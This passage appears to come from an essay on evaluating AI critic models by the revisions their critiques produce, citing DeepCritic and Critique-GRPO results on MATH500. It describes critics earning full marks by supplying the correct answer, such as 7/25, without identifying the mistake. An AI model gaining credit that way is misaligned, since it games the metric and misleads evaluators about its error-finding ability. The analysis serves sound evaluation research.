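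Scoring critiques by the revisions they produce still gives a critic credit for solving the problem itself. *DeepCritic* (2025) compared its own critic with a DeepSeek model that was supposed to stop at the first wrong step but often continued to the end and gave the correct answer. On six tests of finding the first error or recognising a correct solution, the DeepSeek model averaged 63.4 and DeepCritic 67.1. But when a 7-billion-parameter model revised its solutions to the MATH500 problems, it reached 80.0% with the DeepSeek model's critiques and 77.2% with DeepCritic's. Grading by revisions alone would therefore favour the DeepSeek model, even though it was worse at finding errors.

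In the extreme case, the critique contains only the correct answer and a statement that the solution is wrong. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) includes critiques of this type, such as one that gives the correct answer as 7/25. A reviser can copy that number, and the critic then gets full marks even though neither has identified the mistake.

Removing final answers from critiques before the reviser sees them would help with exam questions, but it would take away the useful part of the video critiques, because a critique like "The man is wearing black" also supplies the answer. Anyone can confirm the colour by watching the clip, whereas confirming an answer of 7/25 means solving the problem.
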